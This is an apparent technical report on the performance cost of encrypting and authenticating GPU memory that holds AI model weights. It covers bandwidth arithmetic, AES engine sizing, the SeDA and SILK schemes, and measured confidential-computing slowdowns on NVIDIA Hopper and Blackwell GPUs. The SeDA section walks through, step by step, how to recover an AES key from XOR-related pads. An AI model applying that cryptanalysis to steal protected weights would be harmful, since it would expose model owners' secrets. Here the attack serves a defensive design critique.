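To generate one token for one user, a dense model with 70 billion weights does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured about 1,570 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an NVIDIA B300. At that speed, the arithmetic takes about 0.09 ms. The GPU must also read the weights from memory, which total 70 GB at one byte each. At 8 TB/s, roughly the bandwidth of a B200 or B300, this takes 8.75 ms, about a hundred times as long as the arithmetic.

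The 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

Since reading the weights takes nearly all the time, any extra traffic lengthens each token almost in proportion:

| Data stored for protection | Extra traffic | Time per token | Tokens per second |
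|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.75 ms | 114 |
| 7-byte version number and 8-byte tag per 64 bytes | 23.4% | 10.8 ms | 93 |
| 8-byte tag per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 9.8 ms | 102 |
| 8-byte tag per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 8.9 ms | 113 |

The CPU-style scheme in the second row would also need a hash tree, which the calculation leaves out. The last two rows assume that the chip computes its own version numbers, as MGX does, and reads only whole blocks.

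A server usually generates text for many users at once and uses each weight it reads for all of them. With about 100 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But each conversation has its own KV cache of earlier tokens. Suppose the model has 80 layers and each layer stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then has a 3.3 GB cache, which the GPU reads again for every new token. With 32 such conversations, the caches add up to 105 GB, more than the weights, and memory is still the bottleneck.

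Protection data also take up memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. If nothing else used that memory, it would hold the weights and 34 of these conversations. Tags for 512-byte blocks would reduce the number of conversations to 33, and the CPU-style scheme to 23.

Processing a prompt is much less sensitive to extra memory traffic than generating tokens is. The GPU processes the prompt's tokens together, so a 2,000-token prompt needs about 180 ms of arithmetic but only one read of the weights, which takes 8.75 ms. Most of the extra traffic can overlap with the arithmetic.

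### How many encryption engines a GPU would need

AES processes 16 bytes at a time, so encrypting 8 TB/s takes 500 billion AES operations per second. For GuardNN, Hua and colleagues cite a 28 nm AES engine that handles 991 Mb/s, takes up 0.0031 mm² and uses 3.85 mW. A GPU would need about 65,000 of these engines, which would take up 200 mm² and use 250 W. That is almost a quarter of the 1,100 W per-GPU power limit NVIDIA set in its own tests of the B300.

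Small AES engines are a poor choice at 8 TB/s. The first four columns below give Xuan and colleagues' figures for three AES designs. The other columns show what 8 TB/s would require if each engine ran at 1 GHz.

| Design | Cycles per 16 bytes | Logic gates | Energy per 16 bytes | Engines | Total gates | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 pJ | 168,000 | 504 million | 384 W |
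| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 195 pJ | 5,500 | 51 million | 97 W |
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165 pJ | 500 | 39 million | 83 W |

A pipelined engine works on several blocks at once, each at a different stage of the cipher. It is 26 times as large as the serial engine but 336 times as fast. Xuan and colleagues prefer the parallel design, which suits a phone chip that needs little bandwidth, but a GPU could make full use of hundreds of pipelined engines.

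At 28 nm, a logic gate occupies about half a square micrometre, so 39 million gates would take up roughly 20 mm². Recent processes fit around ten times as many gates into the same area, which would reduce this to a few square millimetres, though power normally falls by a smaller factor. The estimate excludes the circuits for tags and the extra rounds of AES-256, which has 14 to AES-128's 10.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of the power an H100 would need for encryption with tags. At 75 operations per byte and 3 TB/s, this would take about 11 percent of the GPU's power, or nearly 80 W for a 700 W card. Pipelined engines would use 31 W for encryption alone. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that the higher one includes tags and is based on the GPU's general arithmetic capacity, which is less efficient than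 a dedicated circuit.

Jain and colleagues give no measurements to support their claim that encrypting HBM would slow memory access too much. The estimates above suggest that encryption would use significantly more power, but counter mode can hide most of the latency.

Tags add more delay because the GPU can't check a block until all of it arrives. Suppose the GPU's 8 TB/s comes from 256 equal memory channels. A 512-byte block then takes 16 ns to arrive on one channel, and an 8 KB block takes 262 ns. The GPU can keep data flowing by requesting later blocks early, but it has to buffer them until they are checked. Buffering one block per channel takes 128 KB with 512-byte blocks and 2 MB with 8 KB blocks. Requesting blocks early doesn't help when the GPU needs the contents of one block to find the address of the next.

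### SeDA's shared pads

*SeDA* generates several pads from one AES operation to avoid the hardware overhead of many engines. Using the same pad for every 16-byte segment of a block would be unsafe. If the most common segment contains only zeros, its ciphertext is the pad itself, and an attacker can use it to decrypt the other segments.

SeDA therefore changes the pad for each segment with AES's round keys. AES expands its secret key into a series of these keys, one for each round, so the engine already has them. If P is the AES output for a block's address and version number, then

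pad 1 = P XOR round key 1

pad 2 = P XOR round key 2

Each additional pad needs only an XOR. Xuan and colleagues extended the scheme, and in their simulations area and power stayed almost constant as the required bandwidth increased.

Their security argument is that XORing a pseudorandom value with a fixed unknown value gives another pseudorandom value. This is true of each pad separately, but the standard security argument for counter mode requires all the pads *together* to look random. Ordinary counter mode achieves this by using a different AES input for every pad. SeDA's pads have a simple relationship:

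pad 1 XOR pad 2 = round key 1 XOR round key 2

The right-hand side is the same for every block in memory. An attacker who knows 32 bytes of plaintext in one block can calculate it from the ciphertext and then use it to compute the XOR of the corresponding two segments in every other block.

With a 128-bit key, the attacker can go further and recover the key itself. Each round key consists of four words, and AES computes the next round key from the old one as follows:

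new 1 = old 1 XOR g(old 4)

new 2 = old 2 XOR new 1

new 3 = old 3 XOR new 2

new 4 = old 4 XOR new 3

The function g is public, and anyone can reverse it. XORing the two round keys word by word gives g(old 4), new 1, new 2 and new 3. The attacker reverses g to get old 4, then XORs old 4 with new 3 to get new 4. The attacker now has the whole new round key and can run the key expansion backwards to get the original AES key, then decrypt everything stored under it.

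The attack needs very little known plaintext. Activations often contain runs of zeros, and SeDA assumes this in its attack on shared pads. A fine-tuned model may also have layers identical to those of its public original.

The extended version chooses among 1,024 combinations of ten round keys, but this barely helps because the XOR of any two pads in a block is still one of those combinations. About a dozen known examples would normally let the attacker work out the whole set with linear algebra, then test whether each member is the XOR of two consecutive round keys. For blocks that need more pads, SeDA suggests mixing the address and version number into the key before expanding it. An attacker who recovered the mixed key could remove the address and version number, which are not secret.

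SeDA uses a separate key for its tags, so this attack would expose the model but would not let the attacker alter it undetected. Combining tags into layer tags was the main reason the reported slowdown stayed under 1 percent, and designers can do this without shared pads. To keep the weights secret, they should use a separate AES operation for every 16 bytes, or another cipher with an established security argument.

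### Hiding checks inside the weights

SILK, the integrity scheme by Qi and colleagues, reduces tag traffic by hiding short checks in the weights themselves. It is designed for models whose weights have only a few bits each. With four-bit weights, the method works as follows:

1. The software divides the weights into units of 256 bytes, or 512 weights. A secret key and the preceding units determine a 36-bit check for each unit.
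2. The software flips the lowest bits of some weights so that together they encode the check. Many combinations would work, so it looks for one that does little harm to the model and adjusts later weights to compensate.
3. After 32 units, or 8 KB, it adds an ordinary 128-bit tag.
4. When the accelerator reads the weights, it can use a unit once that unit and the next have passed their checks. Results can leave the chip only after the tag has passed too.

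Flipping bits to encode a check would normally change the data that the check covers. SILK avoids this by including a unit's lowest bits in the next unit's check, which is where a change to those bits shows up.

For activations and the KV cache, SILK stores the check in spare codes where possible. A signed eight-bit number can represent −128, for example, but many models use only −127 to 127. SILK treats −128 as a second code for zero, so each zero can carry one bit of the check without changing its value.

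The changes had little effect on accuracy. With four-bit weights, they raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 0.4 percent on average. On a set of school mathematics problems, checks in an eight-bit KV cache reduced the score by 0.4 points, which was within the margin of error.

Qi and colleagues measured the slowdown with a detailed hardware simulation of a small accelerator reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They compared SILK with conventional tags at two memory speeds:

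| Checks | Extra traffic | Slowdown, 4 bytes per cycle | Slowdown, 16 bytes per cycle | Buffer per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILK | 0.2% | 0.41% | 1.07% | 1 KB |
| 4-byte tag per 256 bytes, plus 16-byte tag per 8 KB | 1.76% | 1.95% | 2.74% | 0.5 KB |
| 8-byte tag per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 1.76% | 7.53% | 0.5 KB |

SILK needs more buffer space than these schemes because each unit waits for the next one's check. But a scheme with only one tag per 8 KB would need 32 KB per stream, while SILK at a comparable strength would need 2.5 KB. SILK had a larger slowdown in the worst test, at 4.6 percent compared with 3.1 percent.

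The checking circuit and its memory occupy 0.0485 mm² in a simulated 7 nm process, or 25 percent of this small accelerator. The circuit runs at 600 MHz and processes eight bytes per cycle, or 4.8 GB/s. A GPU with 8 TB/s of bandwidth would need nearly 1,700 copies, whose logic alone would occupy about 43 mm² and use 9 W. The test at 16 bytes per cycle assumed a faster cryptographic engine whose timing Qi and colleagues had not yet verified. SILK would therefore probably need a redesigned circuit to be practical for a large GPU.

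SILK works best when the accelerator reads data in order, which is how language models read nearly all their bytes. To read a random 512-byte piece of the weights, SILK transfers 8.7 times as much data and takes 5.3 times as long as a scheme with an eight-byte tag per 256 bytes. It did better in a simulation of the table that locates each part of the KV cache, which the accelerator must check before requesting that part. These lookups slowed generation by 0.41 percentage points with SILK, compared with 6.07 with one tag per 8 KB.

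Because SILK provides no encryption, an owner with secret weights would still need enough AES engines for the full memory bandwidth.

### Training

Memory protection should slow training less than text generation because the accelerator uses each weight for every token in a batch. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a single B300 would take about four and a half minutes to process a batch of one million tokens at the speed Yin and Wang measured.

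The training software then updates every weight. Adam, a common update method, keeps several numbers for each weight. If they take up 16 bytes in total, reading and writing them moves 2.24 TB, which takes 0.28 seconds at 8 TB/s. Even 23.4 percent extra traffic would add less than 0.07 seconds. A real training run would divide both the arithmetic and the memory traffic among many GPUs, so the ratio between them would be similar. The MGX simulation left out the weight update, which would therefore matter little with a batch this large but more with a small one.

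Training also writes and rereads large amounts of activations, so tags and encryption engines have to cover traffic in both directions. TensorTEE, a 2024 design by Han, Zheng and colleagues, protects data in units of whole tensors across different kinds of processor. Qi and colleagues group it with SeDA and Securator among designs that compute on data before checking them. Late checks need particular care in training because an altered gradient could change the weights, and every later step would build on the error. The accelerator should hold back each weight update until the checks on its gradients have passed.

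### Measured slowdowns on Hopper and Blackwell

The published tests of NVIDIA's confidential computing mainly measure the overhead of protecting the links between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs. They do not show the overhead of encrypting HBM, because the HBM in these GPUs holds plaintext (almost certainly so in the B200 and B300). The table compares text generation with confidential computing on and off.

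| Test | GPUs | Model and simultaneous requests | Software setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | 1 H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, default | 11% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, overlap off | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 | vLLM, default | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 | vLLM, overlap off | 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 | SGLang, unpatched | 39% |
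| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 | SGLang, patched | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 | SGLang, patched | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 | SGLang, patched | 1.0–7.5% |

vLLM and SGLang are programs that run language models for many users. Both normally overlap two tasks, sending the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. With confidential computing on, this transfer goes through an encrypted bounce buffer and blocks the CPU thread that requested it. The GPU then has to wait for its next commands. In the unpatched SGLang test, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 percent.

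Turning the overlap off raised the B300's protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. This was almost as fast as an unprotected GPU with the same setting, but still 9 percent slower than one with the overlap on. Asad and Grunseid instead moved the blocking transfer to a separate CPU thread, so the main thread could keep preparing work.

The cause of the delay is less clear than how to fix it. Yin and Wang traced 1.54 of the 1.56 extra seconds on the B300 to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each of which also allocated new memory. But reusing the memory did not make the model faster. The profiler was probably counting time the copies spent waiting behind other transfers.

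Sending commands to the GPU also takes longer. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each command took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing and 3.45 without. A step with 185 commands therefore takes about 2.3 ms longer. Software can reduce this delay by recording many commands as a CUDA graph, which the CPU sends as one unit. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown per step from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

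Encrypting NVLink traffic slows systems with several GPUs further. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18 percent less bandwidth between B200s, and small transfers took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Throughput fell most when the GPUs spent much of their time processing prompts, which requires them to exchange large amounts of data. With 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4 percent of its throughput when writing 256-token answers, but only 1.1 percent in the same series when writing 2,048-token answers. Repeated runs of the longer test gave the 3 percent in the table. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved that loss to 1.5 percent and kept 94 percent of the throughput.

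Training requires even more communication. On eight B200 GPUs, confidential computing lengthened each training step by 13 percent for a dense model with 41 billion weights and by 11 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. Asad and Grunseid attribute this entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They summarize the slowdown as 10 to 13 percent, which leaves out the dense model's 24 percent slowdown with eight-bit arithmetic.

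NVIDIA's headline figure for confidential computing is 98 percent of normal performance, but the average across its 14 published test settings is about 96 percent. The results are still broadly consistent with Asad and Grunseid's for patched software. Chrapek and colleagues also identify encrypted CPU-GPU transfers and slower command launches as the main causes of slowdown on the H100.

Memory protection slows large transfers much more than normal text generation. Yin and Wang found that it cut the speed of copying data to a B300 from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GB model, took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with one that used several encrypted channels in parallel.

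The slowdown is worse if the model does not fit in GPU memory. NVIDIA's unified memory system then moves pages between the CPU and GPU as programs need them. In *LÆGIS*, Yang and Jog found that the CPU encrypted these pages at only 1.3 GB/s, so encrypting 70 GB would take 54 seconds. They propose encrypting pages in advance, which made programs in their simulations run 2.2 times as fast on average as on the existing confidential system. The design tracks the pages' encryption counters in HBM without a hash tree, so its security depends on trusting that memory.

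### The missing test of encrypted video memory

Tests on the RTX PRO 6000 could directly measure the cost of memory encryption, since NVIDIA says the card encrypts traffic to its GDDR7 memory. Yin and Wang tested this card but did not isolate that cost. They published a test of the GPU's own memory only for the B300, and they describe GPU memory in general as protected by access control rather than encryption.

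In that B300 test, memory bandwidth fell 9 percent, from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s, when the testers turned on confidential computing. They don't explain the drop. HBM encryption is an unlikely cause. The result also comes from a single run that reached well under the memory's full speed. Matrix multiplication was only 0.2 percent slower.

Yin and Wang report that turning on confidential computing reduced the RTX PRO 6000's throughput by about 10 percent in a language-model test where the B300 lost 26 percent. If turning on confidential computing also turns on the RTX PRO 6000's memory encryption, encryption reduced throughput by at most about 10 percent in that test, and probably much less, because slower CPU-GPU transfers contributed to the loss. If the card always encrypts its memory, the test doesn't measure encryption's effect on throughput.

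A better test would read a large array repeatedly from the card's own memory, with no CPU transfers during the timed period, and compare the bandwidth with encryption on and off. Generating text for one user from a model that nearly fills the memory would then show how much any difference in bandwidth affects generation speed. Even these tests might not measure the overhead of tags and freshness checks, which NVIDIA does not mention for this card.
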